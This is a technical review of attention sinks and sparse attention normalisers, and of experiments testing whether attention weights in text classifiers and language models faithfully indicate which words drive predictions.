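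Sparsemax can solve the trigger task perfectly with a complete sink. In this solution, every ordinary query gives the marker a score of 1 and all other tokens 0, and the trigger's query does the reverse. At ordinary positions, the marker's lead of 1 is enough for sparsemax to give it a weight of exactly 1. At the trigger, the other tokens share the weight equally and the marker gets none. If the value matrix maps the marker to zero and copies everything else, every output is exactly right. Softmax can only approach this solution, because it always leaves some weight on the other tokens.

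Ordinary top-k selection also meets the two conditions. A new key either fails to enter the top k and changes nothing, or replaces a lower-scoring key and makes the softmax denominator larger. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes language models with a related design, in which a separate component scores blocks of earlier tokens and the head applies softmax only to the tokens in the selected blocks. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because the separate scores determine which tokens enter the softmax, but sinks still appeared. The component was not forced to select the first block, yet it did so with high probability in all layers and heads. In the two layers shown, every sampled head put a substantial share of its weight on the first token.

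There appears to be no published measurement of sinks in a language model trained with entmax. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a small entmax model in *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling*. They argue that entmax cannot fundamentally resolve sinks because its weights still add up to one, but they report sink measurements only for softmax and their own method. The argument from Ran-Milo's conditions predicts sinks wherever an entmax head needs a no-op, but not how many heads need one.

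### Limiting mixing, and the pull of training

Barbero and colleagues accept that sinks act as approximate no-ops, and argue that having many of them helps a network by keeping it from mixing its tokens too much. Each attention layer replaces vectors with averages of vectors, so in a deep model or a long text the representations of different tokens can become hard to tell apart. They bound how strongly one token's input can affect another token's final vector by summing over all the paths between the two, each weighted by the attention weights along it. Attention to the sink leaves less weight for those paths, which lowers the bound.

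Barbero and colleagues tested whether sinks limit mixing between tokens by changing one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much further when they removed the beginning marker, and the attention maps became smoother. This fits the account, though prompts without the marker may also have been rare in the model's training data. Better support comes from the account's prediction that sinks should be stronger in larger models and after training on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues report the first pattern in the Llama 3.1 family and the second in models they trained themselves.

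A sink can serve both purposes, since a head that adds nothing at a position also mixes nothing into it. But a head could also avoid mixing by attending only to its own position. This would not be a no-op, because it would still add that position's value vector. Entmax also limits mixing directly, by giving some tokens zero weight. If sinks mainly served to limit mixing, we would expect fewer of them in entmax models than in softmax models, whereas the need for no-ops would be the same in both.

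A third explanation is that training produces sinks. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, argue that a head that needs a constant output could spread its weight over many tokens, so this need does not explain why a single token gets nearly all the weight. They study a simplified head whose scores and value vectors are all free parameters. Training raises a token's score when its value vector helps more than the weighted average does. It also changes the value vectors of high-weight tokens fastest. These two effects reinforce each other, so a token's small initial lead grows.

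With a classification loss, this process provably ends with all the weight on one token, even though many solutions that spread the weight more evenly would fit equally well. When the model must instead match a fixed target vector, the loss shrinks too quickly for the process to finish, and the weights become only partly concentrated. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid or ReLU, applied to each score separately, removed the effect in simulations. The proof leaves out random sampling and step sizes, and assumes that the gradient always points along one fixed direction.

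Varre and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers to complete a pair of tokens that had appeared earlier in a random sequence. They counted a head as a sink if it gave the first token more than 90% of its weight at positions where there was nothing to predict. Models whose attention weights were positive and added up to one consistently had more sinks than models that used the same functions without normalisation. In two 7-billion-parameter language models with matched training, softmax heads concentrated much more of their weight on one token than sigmoid heads did.

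This account and Ran-Milo's disagree about whether a sink serves the task or is a by-product of training, but both depend on the attention weights summing to one. Varre and colleagues did not analyse sparsemax or entmax. For tokens with nonzero weight, gradients in the entmax family depend on how each token differs from an average, as they do in softmax, so a similar process seems likely among those tokens.

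### Other ways for a head to do nothing

If the sum of one causes sinks, the remedy is to let a head's total contribution fall towards zero. The smallest change adds a term to the softmax denominator:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

With b = 0, the extra term is a constant of 1. In the four-token example, with scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.2 and −1.0, the weights then add up to 0.93. Lowering all four scores by 5 reduces this total to 0.08, whereas ordinary softmax weights would not change. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, use a version in which each head learns its own b. The term acts like an extra token whose value is always zero, so the head still has a sink, but the sink is no longer a real token.

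The remedy worked only in part when the MiniMax researchers tried it in a model with 10 billion parameters. In some heads, the learned term took most of the weight that would have gone to the first token, but in others it took little and the first token remained the sink. This fits the view that training favours whichever sink takes more weight early on. Perplexity did not improve consistently, so the researchers left the term out of their final design.

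Another remedy, by Qiu and colleagues (2025), multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. The weights still add up to one, but a gate near 0 makes the whole output small, whichever tokens receive the weight. *Softpick* lists a sink rate of 2.0% for gated attention, compared with 34.9% for softmax. Its own method is a rectified softmax, which gives tokens with low scores a weight of exactly zero and doesn't require the weights to add up to one. The paper reports that this eliminated sinks.

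Threshold differential attention (TDA), proposed by Huang and colleagues, also starts from a rectifier. A weight is positive only if its score exceeds a threshold that rises with the length of the text, and TDA then subtracts a second map of the same kind from the first. Huang and colleagues measure sinks by dividing the first token's average share of the weight by what that average would be if all weights were equal. This ratio rose sharply with text length under softmax and stayed near or below 1 under TDA. However, the ratio can rise under softmax even if the first token's share stays constant, because the equal share shrinks as texts get longer. A first token with a constant half of the weight would have a ratio of about 10 at 100 tokens and 67 at 1,000.

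To compare prediction, they trained variants of GPT-2 with 162 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. Lower loss is better:

| Attention | Validation loss | Exact zeros | Can the head's output shrink to zero without a sink? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.120 | 0% | No |
| Softmax with gated output | 3.149 | 0% | Yes, through the gate |
| Entmax | 3.194 | 43% | No |
| ReLU | 3.166 | 94% | Yes, when all weights are zero |
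| TDA | 3.119 | 99% | Yes, when all weights are zero |

ReLU attention lost some accuracy when its weights no longer had to sum to one, and TDA recovered that accuracy. The difference between TDA and softmax is too small to count as an improvement. The paper's table gives entmax and another method exactly the same loss, so one of the entries may be a copying error. The result for gates also conflicts with Su and colleagues, who report that gated attention improves performance as well as reducing sinks. Results from a model this small can't show which finding holds at larger scale.

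Huang and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too high, many heads may have no positive weights and the model loses capacity. But for someone reading the attention weights, an empty row is the clearest sign of a no-op. Small weights are harder to interpret, because Huang and colleagues' design rescales each head's output to a standard length. A row with one very small weight can then produce as large an output as a row with one large weight.

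### Reading maps that contain sinks

Sinks affect every method that treats a large weight as a sign of use. Entropy, a common measure of how evenly a head spreads its weight, cannot distinguish a no-op from a retrieval. If a head gives one of 100 tokens a weight of 0.95 and divides the rest evenly, the entropy is about 0.43 nats, compared with 4.61 for equal weights. The figure is the same whether the favoured token is a name the head retrieves or a beginning marker it uses as a sink. Counting nonzero weights has the same flaw, because under sparsemax a complete sink leaves a single weight of 1, which makes an idle head look like the most focused head in the model.

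Averaging over heads and layers makes the problem worse. Suppose the first token gets an average weight of 0.8 in every layer. Attention rollout halves this to account for the residual stream, so each layer moves 40% of the weight still on other tokens to the first. After six layers the first token has 95% of the rollout weight, and after twelve it has 99.8%. In causal models this weight drifts towards the first token even without sinks, as the analysis of weights multiplied through layers showed, but sinks make it happen within the depth of ordinary models. This hides differences between the words that carried the content.

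Kobayashi and colleagues correct much of this by multiplying each weight by the length of its transformed value vector. Suppose a beginning marker has a weight of 0.90 and a vector of length 0.05, while a name has a weight of 0.06 and a vector of length 1.5. Judged by weight alone, the marker appears 15 times as important as the name. After the correction, the values are 0.045 and 0.09, so the marker appears half as important. In BERT, the correction removes much of the separator's apparent importance.

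The corrected numbers should not be rescaled to add up to one in each row. Under sparsemax, a complete sink with a value vector of length 0.05 has a contribution of 0.05, which correctly appears as a nearly blank row. Rescaling would turn that 0.05 back into 1. For gated attention, the correction must also include the gate, because a head with a closed gate has no effect on the output, whatever its weights and value vectors. Even a short vector could matter to later layers if it is added at every position, and some researchers think that sinks supply such a constant bias.

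Tests that delete tokens can err in the opposite direction, by overstating a token's importance. If a softmax head puts a weight of 0.95 on a sink and a total of 0.05 on all other tokens, setting the sink's weight to zero after normalisation removes only its short value vector. Deleting the sink before normalisation multiplies every other weight by 20, so the head writes a large update instead of almost none. If a sparsemax head puts all its weight on the sink, deleting the sink before normalisation moves that weight to tokens that had none. A leave-one-out score would therefore rank the sink among the most important tokens, although the head copied almost nothing from it. The failure that Xiao and colleagues saw when they discarded the first tokens fits this pattern, because the models depended on having somewhere to put their weight rather than on what those tokens contained.

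## Experiments on text classifiers

Most tests of whether attention weights pick out the words that matter use small text classifiers. An encoder turns each word into a vector, one attention layer forms a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a label, such as "positive" or "negative". Each text has a single row of attention weights, so these models are easier to study than a language model with hundreds of heads.

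### Weak correlation and interchangeable weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) proposed two conditions for treating attention as an explanation. The weights should agree with other measures of feature importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction. They normalised attention with softmax, and their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so each word's vector can hold information from every other word. The tasks included rating the sentiment of single sentences (SST) and full film reviews (IMDb), telling hockey posts from baseball posts (20News), and finding diagnoses in hospital records.

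"Attention is not Explanation" used Kendall's tau to measure how closely attention weights and gradients agreed in ranking the words of a text. Tau is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. On IMDb, the average tau was 0.37, which means that about 69% of word pairs were in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Across the classification tasks, the average ranged from 0.08 for one class of 20News to 0.47 for one class of the diabetes records. Comparing attention weights with leave-one-out importance gave similar results.

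Kendall's tau counts every pair of words, so many irrelevant words in a long text could lower it through noise alone. Jain and Wallace reply that such noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out importance. That agreement was, on average, more than 0.2 higher than attention's agreement with either measure.

With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, tau on IMDb rose to about 0.65. Part of this increase is expected because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. In the simpler model, a word's gradient is therefore its attention weight times the sensitivity of its own vector. In the BiLSTM, the word also affects the vectors at other positions, and its own attention weight doesn't scale those effects.

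In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace also tested whether different attention weights would change a classifier's output. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. They measured this difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. The alternatives they found were often close to the maximum. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. The main exception was records that the model classified as showing diabetes, where a few telling words seem to decide the prediction.

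Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the tests on hospital notes. Tau was 0.24 to 0.49 with a BiLSTM and 0.55 to 0.89 with the simple encoder. They also trained models with fixed attention weights derived from a logistic regression on word counts. These weights were quite different from the learned ones, but the models predicted death within a year almost as well. The AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was 0.83 with learned attention, 0.82 with the fixed weights and 0.74 without attention.

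### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of which words those vectors represent. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and reran the final layer. Under softmax, this is equivalent to deleting the corresponding vectors before normalisation, so the remaining vectors can compensate for the missing ones.

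Serrano and Smith's models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. Some models attended to words and others to whole sentences. In the sentence models with recurrent encoders, they removed the sentence with the highest attention weight and, separately, a random sentence. In 84 to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the predicted class, although these models typically attended to ten sentences or fewer. When only one removal changed the class, it was usually that of the highest-weighted sentence.

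They then removed items in order of attention weight until the class changed, and compared this with other orders. Ranking items by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight usually changed the class after fewer removals. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the reverse. Even so, many documents kept their class until a large fraction of the items was gone. Words with tiny softmax weights could therefore be enough to sustain a decision that, judging by the attention map, seemed to depend on a few words with large weights.

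The class changed after fewer removals with an encoder that let each vector draw only on a word's close neighbours than with a recurrent encoder. With no encoder, it changed much sooner still, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent encoders spread the relevant information over many positions. Redundancy in the texts, which would also delay a change of class, cannot alone explain the difference, because the texts were the same for all the encoders.

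Sparse attention would limit the length of such a list. If the experimenter sets the nonzero weights to zero one by one without recomputing the others, no weights are left to rescale after the last one.

### Whether the classifiers needed attention

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepted the finding of weak correlation but disputed the experiments with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained attention layer would produce them. Many sets of weights were bound to give the same prediction, because a binary classifier reduces its weighted average to one number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the original one false.

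They first checked whether the models needed attention at all by training versions with equal weights on every word. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1:

| Task | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20News | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

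*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) dropped the two news datasets, where equal attention weights worked about as well as learned ones, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and called SST borderline. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of tasks, finding that attention weights correlated with feature importance only where the prediction depended on them and the attention layer did more than act as a gate. The comparison with equal weights also suggests that, on hospital notes, some of the gain over a model without attention may come from averaging over all positions rather than from choosing among them.

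Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention weights vary in ordinary training. The weights were fairly stable on SST. They varied widely for records without diabetes, so it means little that a search can also find very different weights for those records.

They also trained models to match the original predictions with different attention weights, using a single set of parameters for all the texts. These models reached average divergences of 0.41 to 0.51 from the original weights, with F1 scores about as high as the originals. On IMDb, one model reached a divergence of 0.691, which means almost no overlap with the original weights, and still had an F1 of 0.888. On diabetes, the same divergence reduced F1 to about 0.65. Alternative weights therefore exist even under this stricter test, but how different they can be without lowering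 F1 depends on the task.

Finally, they used attention weights as fixed guides for a simple network that processes each word separately. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this network too:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
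| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| BiLSTM trained for different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped more than those the simple network learned itself, and the alternative weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. Trained attention weights are therefore not arbitrary. But the test measures whether a word is useful for the task, and a BiLSTM could give a useful word a large weight while basing its prediction on information from elsewhere, so the results are better evidence that the weights are informative than that they are faithful.

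### The same tests with sparse attention

Jain and Wallace hoped that sparse attention would be more transparent, because the words it selects would be "by construction responsible for model output". *Order in the Court* (2021) lists sparsity among several changes to attention that researchers proposed after Jain and Wallace's critique. Meister and colleagues tested whether sparsity makes attention more transparent.

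The experiments used Jain and Wallace's versions of IMDb, SST and 20News, with either a BiLSTM or a transformer with two layers of one attention head each. The hidden vectors had 128 entries. The normalisers were softmax, sparsemax and sparsegen-lin, whose parameter λ makes the weights sparser as it rises towards 1. Accuracy with softmax was between 0.79 and 0.91.

For each text, they compared the attention weights with the importance of the words and with the importance of the internal representations, meaning the encoder's output vectors at the words' positions. They measured both kinds of importance by gradients and by leaving out one item at a time. Each cell gives the average tau with softmax, followed by the average tau with sparsemax:

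| Encoder and measure | IMDb | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Importance of words* | | | |
| BiLSTM, gradient | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.45 |
| BiLSTM, leave-one-out | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.23 | 0.35 → 0.34 |
| Transformer, gradient | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.72 → 0.67 |
| Transformer, leave-one-out | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.05 → 0.14 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
| *Importance of representations* | | | |
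| BiLSTM, gradient | 0.77 → 0.98 | 0.78 → 0.98 | 0.80 → 0.97 |
| BiLSTM, leave-one-out | 0.79 → 0.98 | 0.70 → 0.99 | 0.49 → 0.98 |
| Transformer, gradient | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.62 → 0.76 | 0.89 → 0.88 |
| Transformer, leave-one-out | 0.10 → 0.19 | 0.05 → 0.15 | 0.16 → 0.25 |

In the BiLSTM, attention agreed much more closely with the gradient importance of word representations than with that of the words themselves. With softmax on IMDb, agreement was 0.77 for representations and 0.36 for words. With sparsemax, it was 0.98 and 0.31. A reader could therefore use the sparse map to identify almost exactly which representations mattered to the final layer, but would learn no more than from the softmax map about which words mattered.

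For words, sparsemax had no consistent effect on agreement, which fell in seven of the twelve comparisons and rose in five, with an average change of about −0.01. Agreement with gradients fell on all three datasets in the transformer but rose sharply on SST in the BiLSTM. The standard deviations, between 0.06 and 0.28, are larger than most of the changes.

The transformer's results also depend heavily on how importance is measured. On IMDb with softmax, the correlation between attention and the importance of representations was 0.76 when importance was measured by gradients and 0.10 when it was measured by leave-one-out. Meister and colleagues write in their appendix that the leave-one-out correlation is stronger for representations than for words in all models, but in the transformer it was weaker or about the same.

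### How zeros affect the correlation

Some of these changes would occur even if sparse attention were no better or worse at finding important items, because of how tau handles ties. Meister and colleagues used a version called tau-b:

τ-b = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / √(pairs untied in ranking 1 × pairs untied in ranking 2)

A text of 179 tokens, the average for IMDb, has 15,931 pairs of tokens. If only ten of its attention weights are above zero, both weights are zero in 14,196 of those pairs, so attention ranks one token above the other only in the remaining 1,735 at most.

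The final layer receives the representations only through the attention weights, so a representation with zero weight has zero importance by either measure. The two rankings therefore agree on all 1,690 pairs with one representation inside the support and one outside. Even if the rankings ordered the ten representations inside the support at random, tau-b would average 1,690/1,735, or 0.97. The BiLSTM's rise from 0.77 to 0.98 on IMDb is thus largely due to the zero weights.

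For words, ties have the opposite effect. Words at positions with zero weight can still affect the output through other positions, so few words will have exactly equal importance. Suppose attention puts all 1,735 pairs in the right order. Tau-b is then 1,735/√(1,735 × 15,931), or only 0.33. This ceiling falls as the weights become sparser:

| Nonzero weights among 179 | Highest possible tau-b with words | Tau-b with representations if the order within the support is random |
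|---|---|---|
| 179 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 1 |

Meister and colleagues found that the correlation between attention weights and word importance on IMDb fell as they raised λ in sparsegen-lin, and took this as a sign that sparser attention may be less faithful. But the maximum possible correlation also falls as more weights are tied at zero, so we would expect a decline even if the head always attended to the most important words. Meister and colleagues do not report how many weights were zero, so we cannot tell how much of the decline comes from ties. If a typical row had ten nonzero weights, a tau-b of 0.31 would be close to the maximum. With 100 nonzero weights, the maximum would be about 0.90 and the same score would be poor.

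By the same argument, the rise from 0.25 to 0.45 in the SST BiLSTM is more impressive, because ties alone would have lowered the maximum. SST sentences average 19 tokens, and at that length the maximum with five nonzero weights is 0.68. A comparison less affected by ties would count how many of the k words in the support are also among the k most important words.

One set of transformer results doesn't fit this argument. If the transformer's final layer also received the representations only through sparsemax, leave-one-out agreement with representations should have been close to 1 wherever many weights were zero, but it was only 0.15 to 0.25. Perhaps the transformer's weights included few zeros, or the removed representations affected the output by another route.

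### Does sparsity spread information?

Meister and colleagues suggest that a model with sparse attention may compensate by spreading information across its internal representations. If a head can attend to only three positions, training can favour an encoder that moves the information the classifier needs into those three.

Their evidence that an encoder can do this comes from softmax models. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter, they trained attention weights to differ from those of an original model. When they kept the original model's parameters frozen, the BiLSTM's accuracy on IMDb fell from 0.90 to 0.76. When they trained a whole new model, its attention weights were just as far from the original ones, but accuracy stayed at 0.90. The new encoder had apparently stored the information at the positions that the new weights emphasised. The explanation is therefore possible for sparse attention, but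 the experiment does not show that sparse attention causes encoders to do this.

A more direct check is to see how many words influence each representation. Meister and colleagues used gradients to calculate each word's influence on a representation, then took the normalised entropy of these influences. It is 0 when one word has all the influence and 1 when all words have the same influence. If sparse attention led to more mixing, entropy should be higher with sparsemax than with softmax:

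| Encoder | IMDb | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax → sparsemax | 0.71 → 0.72 | 0.75 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax → sparsemax | 0.76 → 0.72 | 0.48 → 0.46 | 0.73 → 0.63 |

Five of the six averages fell and one rose by 0.01. Most of the changes are small compared with the standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.12. The largest change, in the SST transformer, is equivalent to going from about nine equally influential words per representation to about six in a 19-word sentence. These results support Meister and colleagues' main point that a representation does not come close to standing for a single word under either normaliser. They do not support the idea that sparsity increases mixing, and if anything are weak evidence that it reduces mixing.

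Another result concerns the entropy of the words' importance for the final prediction. If sparse attention made a model rely on fewer words, this entropy should fall. Meister and colleagues calculated its correlation with λ:

| Encoder | IMDb | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | −0.935 | −0.675 | −0.866 |
| Transformer | −0.830 | −0.409 | −0.810 |

By their own definition, a larger λ makes attention sparser, so the negative correlations mean that importance became more concentrated as attention became sparser. Yet they conclude the opposite, that "entropy of feature importance increases as we raise the degree of sparsity". The version in the proceedings of the 2021 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics has the same numbers, definition and sentence.

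Either the sentence or the signs of the correlations are wrong. If the printed numbers are correct, they are mild evidence for sparse attention. But they show only the direction of the relationship, not its size, so a correlation of −0.9 could describe a very small fall. Meister and colleagues report that the entropy was quite high in all their settings, so even the sparsest attention did not reduce a prediction to a few important words.

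In Meister and colleagues' experiments, attention to only a few representations did not mean that only a few words were influential, but the results do not establish that sparsity makes attention a worse guide to words. Later work has drawn a broader conclusion from them. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* summarises the paper as finding that sparsity "decreases plausibility", but Meister and colleagues tested no human readers, so they did not measure plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. They had written that sparsity may make it less plausible to use attention as a tool for understanding a model.

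### Limits and larger models

The choice of datasets weakens the comparison further. Wiegreffe and Pinter had dropped 20News because equal weights worked almost as well as learned ones, and had kept SST only as a borderline case. If learned attention weights barely improve a classifier, training puts little pressure on them to match the important words, whichever normaliser it uses. Of the three datasets, attention clearly matters only for IMDb, whose long texts are where ties can distort tau-b most.

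Jain and Wallace say that they do not treat gradients or leave-one-out importance as ground truth, and that any threshold for a "good" correlation is subjective. Wiegreffe and Pinter, and later Meister and colleagues, argue that low correlation alone does not disqualify attention as an explanation. Other ways of evaluating attention can also give different results. For example, Treviso and Martins (2020) found that sparse attention helped to explain classifiers' decisions.

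The models also differ greatly from current language models. They have a few small layers and choose between two labels in the sparse experiments, and most of the work examines only one attention layer near the output. Serrano and Smith warn that attention with several heads or in lower layers might behave differently. They add that a change of predicted class is too crude a test for language modelling, where almost any change to the input might alter the next word. Large transformers mix information over many more layers, which could make each representation correspond less closely to the word at its position, but their heads might also take on different functions, which a single row of weights cannot do.

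Newer work on larger models has mostly addressed a different question. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* measures how few attention heads and edges a task needs after training makes a pretrained transformer's attention sparse. It does not compare attention weights with the importance of words, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the results from classifiers. The paper cautions that sparse circuits "should not be treated as complete explanations of model behaviour". Barez and colleagues likewise describe the benefit of such training as more interpretable attention patterns, and its main drawback as the need to fine-tune an already trained model.

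## Tests with human and machine readers

The experiments on classifiers compared attention weights with numerical measures of importance, without having anyone read an attention map. Whether sparse attention helps a reader is a separate question, which papers first addressed by showing example figures.

### Claims by illustration

Martins and Astudillo trained a network on sentence pairs from SNLI, a public dataset, to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Accuracy was 82.20% with sparsemax attention over the premise, 82.08% with softmax and 80.99% without attention. They printed four pairs with the selected words in bold. For the hypothesis "A boy is riding an animal", the network had selected "rides", "on" and "camel" from the premise. They called this a "compact and more interpretable selection".

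The four pairs came from an earlier paper, so Martins and Astudillo had not searched for pairs that suited sparsemax. But the network had classified all four correctly, and there were no softmax maps of the same pairs for comparison. In one pair, the hypothesis is that a girl is wearing a blue jacket, and the selected words are "a pink coat" and "yellow", which describes a toy golf club. Readers can easily overlook "yellow" because the other words make sense.

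Niculae and Blondel made a similar case for fusedmax with attention maps from a sentence-shortening task, where it marks whole phrases. Peters and colleagues printed the 1.5-entmax weights for one German sentence and its English translation. They also counted the source tokens with nonzero weight across a whole validation set, and found an average per translated token of 24.25 with softmax, 5.55 with 1.5-entmax and 3.75 with sparsemax. These averages show that the two sparse methods generally select few source tokens, but only the one printed example suggests that the selections make sense.

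An example can show that a model sometimes produces a short list of words that fits what people expect, but not how often this happens, what the lists look like when the model is wrong, or whether they are better than the top few words of a softmax map. Readers of the example also know the text and the answer, so they can find a reason for almost any selection.

### Guessing the classifier's decision

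*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) tests whether a reader can guess a classifier's decision from selected words of the text. An explainer picks the words, and the reader sees only those words, without their order. The success rate is the share of texts for which the reader's guess matches the classifier's decision, even when that decision is wrong.

The machine reader was a linear model based on word counts, trained on messages from the explainer under test. Treviso and Martins kept it simple because a more powerful reader might do well even with bad explanations. The classifiers were recurrent networks with one attention layer, like Jain and Wallace's, and used softmax, 1.5-entmax or sparsemax. On each task, the classifiers' accuracies differed by at most one percentage point.

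The explainers sent either a fixed number of words (4 to 10, depending on the dataset) or, for the sparse classifiers, every word with a nonzero weight. The tasks included rating Yelp reviews from one to five stars and telling world news from business news (AG News). The machine reader's success rates, in percent, were:

| Words sent | SST | IMDb | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
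| Random | 69.4 | 67.3 | 92.4 | 58.3 | 75.8 |
| Softmax classifier, largest gradients | 79.4 | 86.3 | 96.5 | 70.5 | 76.7 |
| Softmax classifier, largest weights | 84.2 | 93.1 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 78.7 |
| 1.5-entmax classifier, largest weights | 85.2 | 93.3 | 97.3 | 82.2 | 80.2 |
| 1.5-entmax classifier, all nonzero | 84.0 | 92.6 | 97.3 | 81.4 | 77.3 |
| Sparsemax classifier, largest weights | 85.2 | 93.3 | 95.9 | 82.5 | 82.9 |
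| Sparsemax classifier, all nonzero | 85.2 | 93.2 | 95.9 | 83.6 | 82.0 |

Words selected using attention weights were more useful than those selected using gradients on every task, but some tasks left little room for improvement. On AG News, ten random words were enough to guess 92% of the decisions.

The sparse classifiers often have slightly higher success rates than the softmax classifier, but Treviso and Martins warn that these rates are comparable only between explainers of the same classifier. If one classifier relies more on obvious words, its decisions are easier to guess, whichever explainer picks the words. Sparsemax's four-point lead on SNLI could therefore come from better-chosen words or from more predictable decisions.

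A fairer test of exact zeros compares two messages from the same sparse classifier, one with all the words that have nonzero weight and one with a fixed number of the highest-weighted words. Sending all the words with nonzero weight gave a higher success rate in two of the ten comparisons (by 0.01 points in one of them), the same rate in two and a lower rate in six. The practical advantage of exact zeros is that nobody has to choose the number of words in advance. Sparsemax selected an average of 2.6 words on SST and 24 on Yelp.

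### Human readers and message length

For the human test, Treviso and Martins took 200 texts each from IMDb and SNLI and showed two annotators per dataset the selected words as a shuffled cloud. On SNLI, the annotators also saw the whole hypothesis. The table gives the average number of words shown and the percentage of guesses that matched the classifier's decision. The last column gives, for SNLI only, the percentage that matched the correct answer.

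| Words shown | IMDb words | IMDb success | SNLI words | SNLI success | SNLI correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, largest gradients | 5 | 73.5 | 4 | 65.75 | 76.75 |
| Softmax, largest weights | 5 | 89.25 | 4 | 72.0 | 82.75 |
| 1.5-entmax, largest weights | 5 | 89.25 | 4 | 70.0 | 80.5 |
| 1.5-entmax, all nonzero | 27.2 | 86.5 | 12.9 | 75.25 | 87.0 |
| Sparsemax, largest weights | 5 | 89.0 | 4 | 68.25 | 80.25 |
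| Sparsemax, all nonzero | 12.8 | 87.75 | 8.0 | 72.25 | 85.0 |

On film reviews, the choice of normaliser made almost no difference to how often people guessed correctly. The success rates of 89.25% and 89.0% differ by one guess out of 400. Showing people all the words with nonzero attention worked slightly worse than showing them five words.

On SNLI, people did better when they saw all the words with nonzero attention than when they saw four. But an SNLI premise has only 14 words on average, so the 12.9 words selected by 1.5-entmax were nearly the whole sentence. In every row, the SNLI annotators also agreed with the correct answer more often than with the classifier, by 10 to 13 percentage points. They seem to have used the words to solve the problem themselves, so their answers are weak evidence of how well they understood the classifier.

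On IMDb and SNLI, the machine reader's success rose with message length at first, then fell when the messages became too long. If the explainer sends the whole text, the reader is a second classifier, and the message contains no information about which parts of the text were important to the first classifier's decision.

In a translation test, the reader sees the translation so far and some words from the source sentence, and must guess the model's next word. With no source words, the reader was right about 22% of the time. With the single word that had the largest attention weight, it was right 62.6% of the time under softmax, 62.5% under 1.5-entmax and 62.2% under sparsemax. Sending five words instead of one changed these rates by less than half a percentage point. With the word that had the largest gradient, the reader was right only 35.2% of the time. Attention therefore helped the reader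 predict the model's next word, but the exact zeros produced by 1.5-entmax and sparsemax did not make those predictions more accurate.

### Teaching a student model

*Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) uses explanations only during training, whereas a reader in the guessing game sees the explanation while guessing. A student model learns to copy a teacher's predictions from a small number of examples, and also learns to make its own attention map resemble the teacher's explanation. The test measures how well the student predicts the teacher's output on new inputs without any explanation, which makes it harder for an explanation to help simply by revealing the answer.

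They also trained the explainer to make the student as accurate as possible. It averages each head's scores over all query positions and combines the heads:

map = softmax(Σ λₕ sₕ), with λ = sparsemax(φ)

Here sₕ is the row of average scores from head h, and φ contains one learned number per head. The outer softmax makes the map dense. Sparsemax acts only on the heads and gives many of them a coefficient of zero.

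Students trained on 1,000 film reviews matched the teacher on 83.4% of new reviews without explanations, 85.7% with a plain average of all attention heads, and 92.6% with the learned explainer. Gradient explanations gave 81.2% to 83.0%, no better than having none. The learned explainer's advantage was much smaller on images, where students trained on 9,000 images reached 85.96% with it and 85.92% with the plain average.

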